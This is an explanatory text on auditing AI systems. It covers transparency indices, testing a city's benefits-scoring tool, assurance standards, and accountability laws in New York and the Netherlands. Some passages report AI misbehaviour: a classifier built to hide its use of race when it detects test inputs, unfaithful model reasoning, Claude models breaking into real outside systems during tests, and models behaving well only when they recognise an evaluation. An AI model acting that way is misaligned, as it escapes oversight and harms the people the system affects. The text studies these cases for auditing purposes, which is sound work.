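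Byrne has the stronger argument. If the material would help rivals go faster, that is a good reason not to publish it, and even a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, but it doesn't explain why a few people bound to secrecy can't read it. Anthropic might reasonably doubt that a committee of MPs could interpret the evidence or keep it from leaking. In that case, a second evaluator with no ties to METR could read the evidence that was redacted, under the same terms, and publish whether it would have reached the same conclusion. The redactions could also expire, since a detail that would help a competitor now may be of little use in two years.

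### How open companies and governments are

The best-known measure of AI developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team began in 2023. It scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose about the data, the model and its use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, a year later. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

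Some of that fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators and companies that the team had not scored before, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The gap between 95 and 14 is harder to attribute to the method, because both scores come from the same year and the same set of questions. It suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, although IBM may have fewer valuable secrets to protect than a company at the frontier.

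A high score doesn't mean the disclosures are true or the model is good. A company could earn points for fully describing a poor safety test. Auditors can best use the index as a list of things to ask for. The low-scoring subjects are a fair guide to what the company will resist disclosing.

Transparency is also a problem in government. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, first in a short summary for general readers and then in technical detail. In February 2024, the government made it compulsory for central departments' tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The register held only 33 records by January 2025, according to a critical report on AI in government that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee published that March.

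Thirty-three entries is few for a whole government, but nobody can work out the rate of compliance without a full list of the tools in use. The rate would be respectable if there were 40 tools and dismal if there were 400. An auditor can get round this by drawing a sample from sources outside the register. For one department, the auditor could pick 20 tools at random from contracts, staff interviews and budget papers, and count how many have an entry. If only six do, the register is missing most of the tools it should list. Sampling from the register instead would show only whether the published entries are accurate, which is also worth checking but would make departments that published nothing look better than they are.

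The duty to publish records doesn't extend to local councils, so the imaginary city wouldn't breach it by keeping its scoring system off the public register. The council could still adopt the template voluntarily, and the template would be a convenient audit criterion because its questions are already written. Most claimants will never read a public register, but they will read the letter that stops their payments.

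### Explanations that sound right and aren't

The claimant's letter says that her payment stopped "because of a missing payslip". That reason may have had almost nothing to do with the decision, even though the payslip is missing and the explanation sounds sensible.

An auditor can check the reason given for a decision by changing one detail of the case at a time. Suppose a city investigates any claim that scores above 60, and its letter tells a woman that the system flagged her claim because a payslip was missing. Her claim scored 72. Adding the payslip lowers the score to 70, while leaving it out and listing one past address instead of five lowers it to 48. The payslip was missing, but the system flagged her claim mainly because of her past addresses, so sending the payslip won't prevent an investigation.

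Explanations go wrong in this way for ordinary reasons. The software may pick its wording from a list of stock phrases, or it may have been set up at the city's request never to mention addresses. Tools that estimate each input's contribution, such as LIME and SHAP, can also be misled because they work partly by feeding the model artificial variations of a real case, some of which are unlike any case that would occur. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever it detected an artificial case. The explanations then pointed to the harmless feature. Few suppliers would go to such trouble to deceive a council, but the experiment shows that explanations from these tools can be wrong about how a model treats real people.

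An auditor should be most careful with explanations from language models, because they are the most persuasive. If the auditor asks the letter summariser why it described a family as "coping", its answer is another piece of generated text and may not describe the calculation that produced the word. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and got more questions wrong as a result. Their step-by-step reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern, and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. Newer models may do better, so the auditor should repeat this sort of test on the model the city uses.

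People do the same thing. An investigator may write "inconsistent documents" in the file when the real reason for the decision was a high score on the screen. To check, the auditor could give investigators identical files with different scores attached. If the decisions follow the scores while the written reasons still cite the documents, the city's explanations are unreliable, even though humans wrote them.

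The city can still explain its decisions. It could use a scoring model simple enough for the letter to show the actual calculation, with the points for each fact and the total that triggers a check. A simpler model might catch fewer faulty claims, and the city should measure how many fewer before ruling it out. If the city keeps the complicated model, the auditor should test a random sample of letters by changing the stated reasons, and report the share in which the change made no real difference. Asking claimants whether the letter was clear is a separate test, which the payslip letter would probably pass.

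## Stating how much assurance the audit gives

The city's auditor has finished the fieldwork and has test results, interview notes and a log of what the software company refused to hand over. The council wants to know whether it can keep using the system. A bare "yes" would be a bad answer even if the results were good, because some of the evidence is strong, some is weak, and on a few questions there is none. Councillors who don't know which findings are well supported may rely on the audit where it is weakest.

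### What goes into the report

Accountants have the most developed rules for reporting on assurance work. Their main standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on anything except historical financial information, from greenhouse gas figures to compliance with a law. Auditors who aren't accountants may use it if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as strict as those for accountants.

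A short report on the city's system might contain the following.

| Part | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Scope | The scoring system and the stopping of payments, October 2025 to September 2026. Not the letter summariser |
| Criteria | The council's limit: payment stops for more than seven days on no more than 1% of honest claims |
| Evidence | Payment records show 240 such stops among about 40,000 honest claims, or 0.6%. The auditor traced 200 records back to the original files |
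| Access | Granted: payment records, the live system, six interviews. Refused: test results for earlier versions of the model |
| Conclusion | The city kept within the limit |
| Limits | The result doesn't show whether the stops fell evenly on different groups, or what will happen next year |
| Date | Signed on 4 December 2026. The evidence ends on 30 September |

ISAE 3000 has no separate item for access, but if an auditor can't get enough evidence, it requires them to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. That inference is fair if the company is hiding decisive evidence. In other cases "not tested" is more accurate, since the company may have refused out of legal caution rather than to hide a problem.

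The standard also requires the auditor to keep the conclusion separate from any recommendations, so that the recommendations can't soften an unfavorable conclusion. The summary of the work must not exaggerate what the auditor did. If it names an outside statistician the auditor relied on, it must not suggest that the auditor is any less responsible for the result. The auditor must also sign, which may improve the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial audits in which requiring the lead auditor's signature improved results.

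### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion in positive form, such as "In our opinion, the city kept within the council's limit in all material respects." ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, compares this to the opinion in a statutory audit of accounts.

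For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong and does less work. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the city broke the limit. This statement can be true even if the auditor checked very little, so how much it should reassure a reader depends on what share of the relevant evidence the auditor examined.

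The standard calls for a fuller account of the work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, because a negative conclusion is only as reliable as the search behind it. The auditor must also state that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

In the city's case, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask a manager how officials review stopped payments and then read a few files where mistakes seem likely. For reasonable assurance, the auditor can't rely on the manager's answer alone and must examine how the review is supposed to work and confirm that officials carry it out. If the conclusion relies on those reviews catching mistakes, the auditor must also test whether they do. Even under limited assurance, an auditor who finds a sign of a serious error must keep investigating until the evidence either confirms the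 error or rules it out.

### When a finding is material

An auditor who treated every error as a failure would fail every organisation. Under ISAE 3000, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of the people who use the report. The test is the same at both levels of assurance because it depends on what those people need rather than on how thoroughly the auditor checked.

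Suppose the city's records had left out 200 stopped payments. The true total would be 440, or 1.1% of honest claims, which is over the limit, so the omission is material. Five omissions of 40 payments each would also be material together, though none would change the verdict alone. This is why the standard requires auditors to add up the errors they find, leaving out only the trivial ones.

Some findings are material whatever their size. A single leaked diagnosis in 5,000 letters could be material. The standard lists factors to consider besides quantity, including how many people an error affects, whether someone made it on purpose and whether it breaks the law. It gives no formula for weighing these factors. In one of its examples, an organisation obeys nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth, and the standard leaves the conclusion to professional judgement.

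One part of the definition fits AI badly. The auditor normally considers the needs of users as a group, and considers the needs of particular users only if the audit was set up to serve them. Most councillors might be content with 0.6%, but the few households that need an interpreter would not be if 100 of the 240 stops fell on them. The city can fix this in the contract by naming claimants among the report's intended users and listing the groups whose results the auditor must consider separately.

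When a material problem remains, the auditor has to change the conclusion in one of three ways:

- A *qualified* conclusion means that the result holds except for a stated problem. The city's auditor might use it if records were missing for one benefits office out of twelve.
- An *adverse* conclusion means that the problem undermines the whole claim, as it would if the city had been counting stops of 70 days instead of seven.
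- A *disclaimer* means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. If the company withheld the old letters in an audit of whether the summariser leaks them, this would be the honest choice.

Companies will prefer a disclaimer to an adverse conclusion. A disclaimer gives no assurance, but a careless reader may take it for a technicality.

### Four levels for frontier AI companies

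Two levels of assurance are few for company audits that might last three weeks or three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. Each level rests on different assumptions about the company, which are the most useful part of the scheme.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can catch | What could still escape |
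|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, plus a little internal information | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to model internals, safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; staff ignoring policy | Faults outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
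| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that even well-funded designers didn't foresee |

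Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, because the tools weren't ready. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor must account for all the company's computing power and trust the records of how the company used it. This requires logs that nobody can alter undetected and, at AAL-4, checks on the chips themselves. The paper gives early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if significant investment began soon. Few buyers need AAL-4, which is meant for uses such as checking that the United States and China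 are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

A weakness of the scheme is that each level bundles several things together, so a single number can hide that an audit went deep on one question and ignored the rest of the company. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, for instance, drew on extensive non-public data but concerned only how fast AI was speeding up research. The number also doesn't show whether the verdict was favorable, since an auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

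Brundage and colleagues accept that work at AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some professions' standards. They include this level because it still gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself.

### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent tests of the letter summariser and it passes every one. As with the 5,000 leak-free summaries, the auditor can set the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, equal to 5% and solve for the failure rate:

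*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

So the auditor can state with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The 95% means that if the rate were 1%, about one audit in twenty would still find no failures. In a million uses, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures.

A single failure among the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to nearly 1.6%. If no test fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. For rare but terrible failures, testing alone soon becomes impractical, and the auditor also has to look at how the system works and at what would limit the damage.

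The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 letters and reworded each one ten times, the summariser may handle all ten versions in the same way. In the worst case, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%.

A bigger problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Suppose 5% of claimants write by hand, and the summariser fails on a fifth of their letters. Those failures alone produce an overall failure rate of 1%. If all the test letters are typed, the auditor could run three million of them and never see this failure, because more tests would only narrow the interval around an estimate that leaves out handwritten letters.

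A search of Anthropic's own records went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. But the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident.

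Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as serious as those four. This is much better evidence, but a large search can still look in the wrong place, as the first one did. Claude also did the second stage of the review, on 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, so Anthropic was partly relying on Claude to find Claude's misconduct.

A test of an advanced model can also stop resembling real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A summariser that behaves well only when it detects an auditor would pass all 300 tests, and the results would look genuine.

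Tests can also be too easy to show what a model can't do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR reported that these tasks couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and that it would need to build more hard tasks to do so. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. A reader can see which part of the conclusion came from the tests.

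### How to misquote a careful review

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good example of careful wording that a reader could easily distort. METR considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers never intended. Anthropic had argued that this risk was low as of July.

Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review for METR, agreed as a best guess. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

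METR can consistently affirm that the risk is low and question the methodology, just as a teacher can mark a pupil's answer correct and the working poor. But it is tempting to put only one of these findings in a headline. "METR confirms that Anthropic's models are low-risk" is nearly true but omits the finding that matters most for later models. "METR finds Anthropic's safety case inadequate" is also nearly true, but would lead most readers to think that METR considered the July models dangerous. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both findings in one heading: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

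Other misquotations would be worse. "METR endorses Anthropic's safeguards" reverses the reasoning. "METR audited Anthropic" exaggerates the work, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's internal report. They did not have the broader access that Anthropic later offered METR. Repeating "the risk is low" in December about a newer model applies a July judgement to a model the reviewers never considered.

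That last mistake is the most dangerous because METR attributed the low risk to the model's limited capability. Strong safeguards might have carried over to the next model, but limited capability goes away when a company builds a better one.

Most readers will repeat only one sentence of an audit, so the auditor should put the qualification in the same sentence as the conclusion. For example, an auditor could write, "We think the risk from the July models was low because they lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the company's evidence would not be enough for a more capable model." Some journalists would still quote only the first half, but misleading quotes would be less common than if the caution appeared much later in the report.

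### Audit washing

Suppose the software company pays for an audit of whether its summariser gets claimants' names right. The summariser passes, so the company puts a badge reading "Independently audited AI" on its website, above a description of the whole product, including its scoring system. Critics call this audit washing, even though nothing on the page is false. It usually combines a narrow scope, criteria the system was sure to meet, and a seal that people read as a general endorsement.

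Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, warns of the same sequence, in which an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and customers mistake it for a verdict on the system. ISAE 3000 addresses part of this problem by barring auditors from reporting with a symbol unless a written report is readily available alongside it, for instance through a link.

A link only helps people who click on it. The standard describes a reader who has reasonable knowledge of the subject and is willing to study the information with reasonable diligence. A pension fund's analyst may fit that description, but a claimant looking at a badge on a phone while waiting for the benefits office to answer does not.

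A strong defence of partial audits is that they are better than none. Knowing that the summariser gets names right is useful, and somebody had to check it. If only complete audits were acceptable, there would be very few, and as Desai points out, an assurance process that smaller developers can't afford would leave gaps across the market. Brundage and colleagues similarly defend AAL-1 as a place to start.

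But the defence assumes that people understand how partial the audit was. If the council had planned to test the scores for fairness but dropped the plan after seeing the badge, the audit of names would have left claimants worse off, even though it was accurate. A partial audit is better than none when it adds to what people know, but it can be worse than none when people skip other checks because of it.

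The city can test how people read the badge. It could show the badge to 200 randomly chosen residents and a two-sentence summary of the audit to another 200, then ask both groups whether the auditor had checked that the system treats people fairly. If most of those who saw the badge answered yes, the company would struggle to defend the badge.

The badge could also use more modest wording, such as "Names in summaries checked, version 3, November 2026". This is less appealing as marketing, but it shows readers what the auditor examined and when, and gives them no reason to think that anyone examined the scores. The company could link the badge to a list of what the auditor left out, which should be as easy to find as the list of what passed.

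### When a conclusion expires

ISAE 3000 comes from a field where auditors mostly examine things that don't change, such as last year's emissions. The auditor therefore has no duty to do more work after signing the report, but must respond if facts emerge that might have changed it.

An AI system may change the week after its audit, even if the company doesn't replace the model. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same while someone changes its instructions, its filters, or the tools and data it can reach. If the city lowers the score that triggers an investigation from 60 to 55, the system will flag more honest families even though the model is the same.

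There are three main ways to deal with this.

| Method | How it works | Where it is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry conditions | The conclusion lapses on a set date, or when someone makes a listed change | It costs almost nothing and readers can understand it | Someone has to notice the change and admit to it |
| Retesting | The auditor repeats the tests on a schedule, or after an event such as a new release | It produces fresh evidence | Faults can run unseen between tests |
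| Continuous monitoring | Software records changes and raises an alert when results leave an agreed range | It catches sudden changes quickly | It sees only what it measures, and someone must read the alerts |

Some AI safety reports already include expiry conditions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion about two Claude models also applied to future models within a specified scope. This avoids repeating the work for every small update, but it lets the company judge whether its new model is still within that scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside four companies, is stricter. It begins by stating an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March, which makes clear that its conclusions don't cover later periods.

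A document can change after an auditor reviews it, just as a model can. When Anthropic planned revisions to its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained how they differed. It also promised another review if changes in the final public version affected its opinions. Any auditor who reviews a draft should do the same, or the company may publish a different text with the auditor's verdict on the draft.

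Retesting is becoming a commercial product. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests repeated every quarter. A quarter is a long gap for the city, which handles 40,000 honest claims a year. A fault that appeared the day after a test could affect about 10,000 of them before the next test.

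Continuous monitoring closes that gap for anything a computer can count. It would show within days that the number of flags had doubled, but not that officials had begun to approve every flag without reading the file, unless someone was measuring that.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the audit method to how fast the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, hold extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and leave the fastest-changing behaviour to automated monitoring. A certificate would lose its status automatically if an assumption behind it failed. One precedent is in aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. There is no consensus on how big a change to an AI system must be to require a new audit. Requiring one for every corrected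 typo would make audits unaffordable, but requiring one only for a new model would let the change from 60 to 55 through without a review.

The city can begin with a short list of changes that suspend the conclusion: a new model, a different cut-off score, a new source of data, or a new kind of claim. It shouldn't rely on the company to report them. Each month the auditor could run the same 300 stored claims through the scoring system and compare the scores with last month's. A scoring model of this kind always gives the same claim the same score, so a different score means something has changed. When that happens, the contract should require the company to take its badge down until the auditor has repeated the tests.

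## Holding someone to account for what the audit finds

The city's auditor has reported three problems. The letters that stop payments often give the wrong reason, someone lowered the score that triggers an investigation from 60 to 55 without telling the council, and the letter summariser put one claimant's diagnosis into another's summary. The report doesn't oblige anyone to act. If the city ignores it, claimants are no better off, and the city can still say it had an independent audit.

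### The four parts of accountability

Nearly all lists of AI principles include accountability, but few define it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition suits an audit because anyone can check whether each part exists.

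| Part | What it would look like in the city | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The head of benefits and the software company answer each finding in writing | They answer only the findings they like |
| Questions | Councillors question both in a public meeting, with the auditor present | The council sees a summary, or has nobody who understands the report |
| Judgement | The council votes on whether the answers are good enough | The council "notes" the report and moves on |
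| Consequences | The council can suspend the system, withhold payment or order refunds | Nobody has that power, or nobody uses it |

An audit helps most with the actor's explanation, because it makes vague or false accounts harder to give. The part most often missing is the possibility of consequences, which Bovens treats as essential because without it the actor is only supplying information. Consequences can take forms other than fines. An ombudsman who can't punish anyone may still win redress for people, and a minister may fear television coverage more than a penalty.

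Publishing the report is therefore not enough, because publication doesn't oblige anyone to read it and respond. The auditor usually can't compel a response either. Bovens observes that national audit offices can expose mismanagement but usually can't enforce their advice, so they rely on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency. In the city, the council has to take on parliament's role. If the auditor reports only to the manager who runs the benefits office, there is no forum to hold the office to account.

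### Many hands

When the council asks who is responsible for the wrong reasons in the letters, everyone can truthfully point to someone else. The software company built the tool that picks a phrase from a list. The city asked the company to leave out any mention of past addresses. An official who has since retired approved the list, and the investigators only sent the letters. Responsibility for the leaked diagnosis is even harder to assign, because a third firm supplied the language model inside the summariser.

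When many people contribute to what an organisation does, it is hard to tell who is responsible. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and says an organisation's conduct is often the product of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person according to what they did. Picking any member is unfair in all but the smallest organisations. Judging each person by their own contribution is fairest, but it requires records that most organisations don't keep.

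The city can combine three of these. It should answer to the claimant as a single body, because a family that has lost its rent money shouldn't have to work out which contractor was at fault. The head of benefits should answer to the council. The city can then use its records to recover money from the company or discipline an official who ignored a warning.

Suppliers may also have to answer to outsiders. In 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant, Derek Mobley, pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

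A responsibility record makes it easier to hold someone to account. Before the system goes live, the city lists each decision that could harm someone, such as the choice of training data or the cut-off score, along with who makes it, who must approve it and who can reverse it. After an audit, each finding gets one owner, a deadline and a test to show whether the problem is gone.

| Finding | Who contributed | Owner | Deadline | What closes it |
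|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off lowered to 55 without approval | A benefits manager; the company, which made the change | Head of benefits | 2 days | The auditor confirms that the live system uses 60. Staff review every claim flagged at 55 to 59 |
| Letters give the wrong reason | The company's software; the city's list of phrases | Head of claimant services | 30 days | The auditor changes the stated reason in 100 new cases and the result changes with it |
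| Summary leaked a diagnosis | The model supplier; the company | City data protection officer | Same day to switch it off | The city tells both claimants. The summariser stays off until it passes a new test |

Every owner works for the city, even where the company must do the repair, because the council can summon its own officials but has only a contract with the company. That contract should require the company to fix faults and explain them in public. The owner also needs a budget and the authority to stop the system. Without both, naming an owner only decides in advance who will be blamed. Missing a deadline must have a consequence, and the simplest is to switch off the affected part of the system until the council votes to turn it back on.

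### Following up from inside and from above

Much of this is older than the current generation of AI. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance to design an internal audit that runs alongside development. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could hurt.
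2. Mapping: they record who is building it and who made which decisions.
3. Collecting documents: they gather descriptions of the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they look for failures, concentrating on the harms they identified earlier.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the organisation's stated principles, write a plan to fix the faults, and may advise against launching.

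The second and fifth stages matter most for accountability. An auditor who maps decisions while people are making them doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory after something goes wrong. But the paper illustrated the process with invented cases, so it doesn't show whether managers follow the plan. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, point out that internal auditors may struggle to get the people in charge to act, and that employers can retaliate against them or censor their results.

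The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI framework in 2021. The framework groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors procedures for checking the answers. Under governance, for example, an agency should be able to show who is responsible for what, and under monitoring it should have considered when to keep or retire the system.

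GAO's way of following up on recommendations is more useful to copy than its checklist. GAO can't force an agency to do anything, but an agency that receives a recommendation has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it has done about it, and GAO publishes the status of each recommendation. Officials who might otherwise ignore a finding know that someone will ask about it in six months. The city could do the same by posting a one-page list of recommendations on its website and having the council review it every quarter until every item is closed.

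### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides a rare chance to see what happens when AI audits are compulsory. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems.

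The law and the rules under it, collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), apply to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer who uses such a tool has three main duties:

1. An independent auditor must have done a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
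2. The employer must publish a summary of the results, with the date of the audit and where the data came from.
3. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it, and explain how to ask for an alternative.

To count as independent, an auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone the employer or vendor employs during the audit, and anyone with a financial interest in either. The rules don't treat the audit fee as such an interest, so the auditee can still choose and pay its auditor.

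The law has some striking gaps. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and employers don't have to provide an alternative when a candidate asks for one. Because there is no pass mark, this law lets an employer whose tool selects Black women at 40% of the rate for white men publish that figure and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* lists penalties of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Those are small sums for a large employer, although each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

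The biggest gap is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer who thinks its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it has no duties, and needn't tell anyone. Auditors have a lot of freedom too, because according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave open how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. The rules also allow some historical data to be left out if the choice is disclosed.

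In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. They had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for published audits and for notices about automated tools. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't show that the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law, since some may have used no such tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Nobody outside the company can tell these employers from ones that are ignoring the law, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, or that employers with bad results dropped the tool or found a reason not to publish. For the regulator to tell the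 difference, the law would have to require employers to register every tool they use, including those they consider exempt.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 may not be violations, since the Comptroller's staff faced the same uncertainty about scope as the students did. But a gap that wide suggests that the department wasn't looking very hard.

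The department mostly waited for complaints, and it had received two in about two years. In the Comptroller's test, three-quarters of calls to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The Comptroller also said, in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them. This makes complaints a poor way to enforce a disclosure law, because candidates don't know to complain when an employer discloses nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the overall verdict as "ineffective".

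The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of them. Law firms have begun to warn employers to expect stricter checks. The duties and penalties were still the same in June 2026. A good test of whether the promises have changed anything would be for the Comptroller to sample another 32 companies and repeat the count.

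New York's law produces some explanation from employers, but little else on Bovens's list. No forum has to question or judge the results. Employers can face consequences for failing to publish an audit, but not for what it finds. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the required tests as a minimum set and list problems that include unreliable data and groups the tests leave out. They run a firm that sells software for these audits, so they presumably want more and better laws of this kind.

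### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is a public auditor, not a court of law, that checks the government's spending and performance. It chooses what to examine and doesn't depend on the bodies it audits for its fee. In 2021 it worked with government bodies to write a list of basic requirements for algorithms, because the government had none. It then picked nine algorithms in use, favouring those with a large effect on citizens and a high risk of misuse, and tested them against the list.

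The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met every requirement. Those three match traffic fines to number plates, decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and check benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had a system that forecast where crime would happen and had never checked it for bias.

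Two of the failures are typical cases of the problem of many hands. The migration directorate and the office for identity data had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the supplier on who was responsible for what. The identity office couldn't check for itself whether the software judged passport photographs correctly, so it couldn't tell whether the software rejected some groups' photographs more often.

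Responses to the audit were mixed. The state secretary for digitisation took immediate action. But the court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to contradict the state secretary's intentions. After seeing the result, the responsible minister argued that the court should have tested the police system against the act on police data, not general data protection law. In the answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the minister said it was impossible to predict whether using that act would have led to a different result.

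The police went on using the system for another three and a half years. They phased it out from 1 December 2025, and the Algorithm Register's entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, attributes the decision to one of their own regular evaluations. The newspaper NRC reported that they had dropped it quietly, which led to questions in parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). The 2022 audit may have contributed to the decision, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

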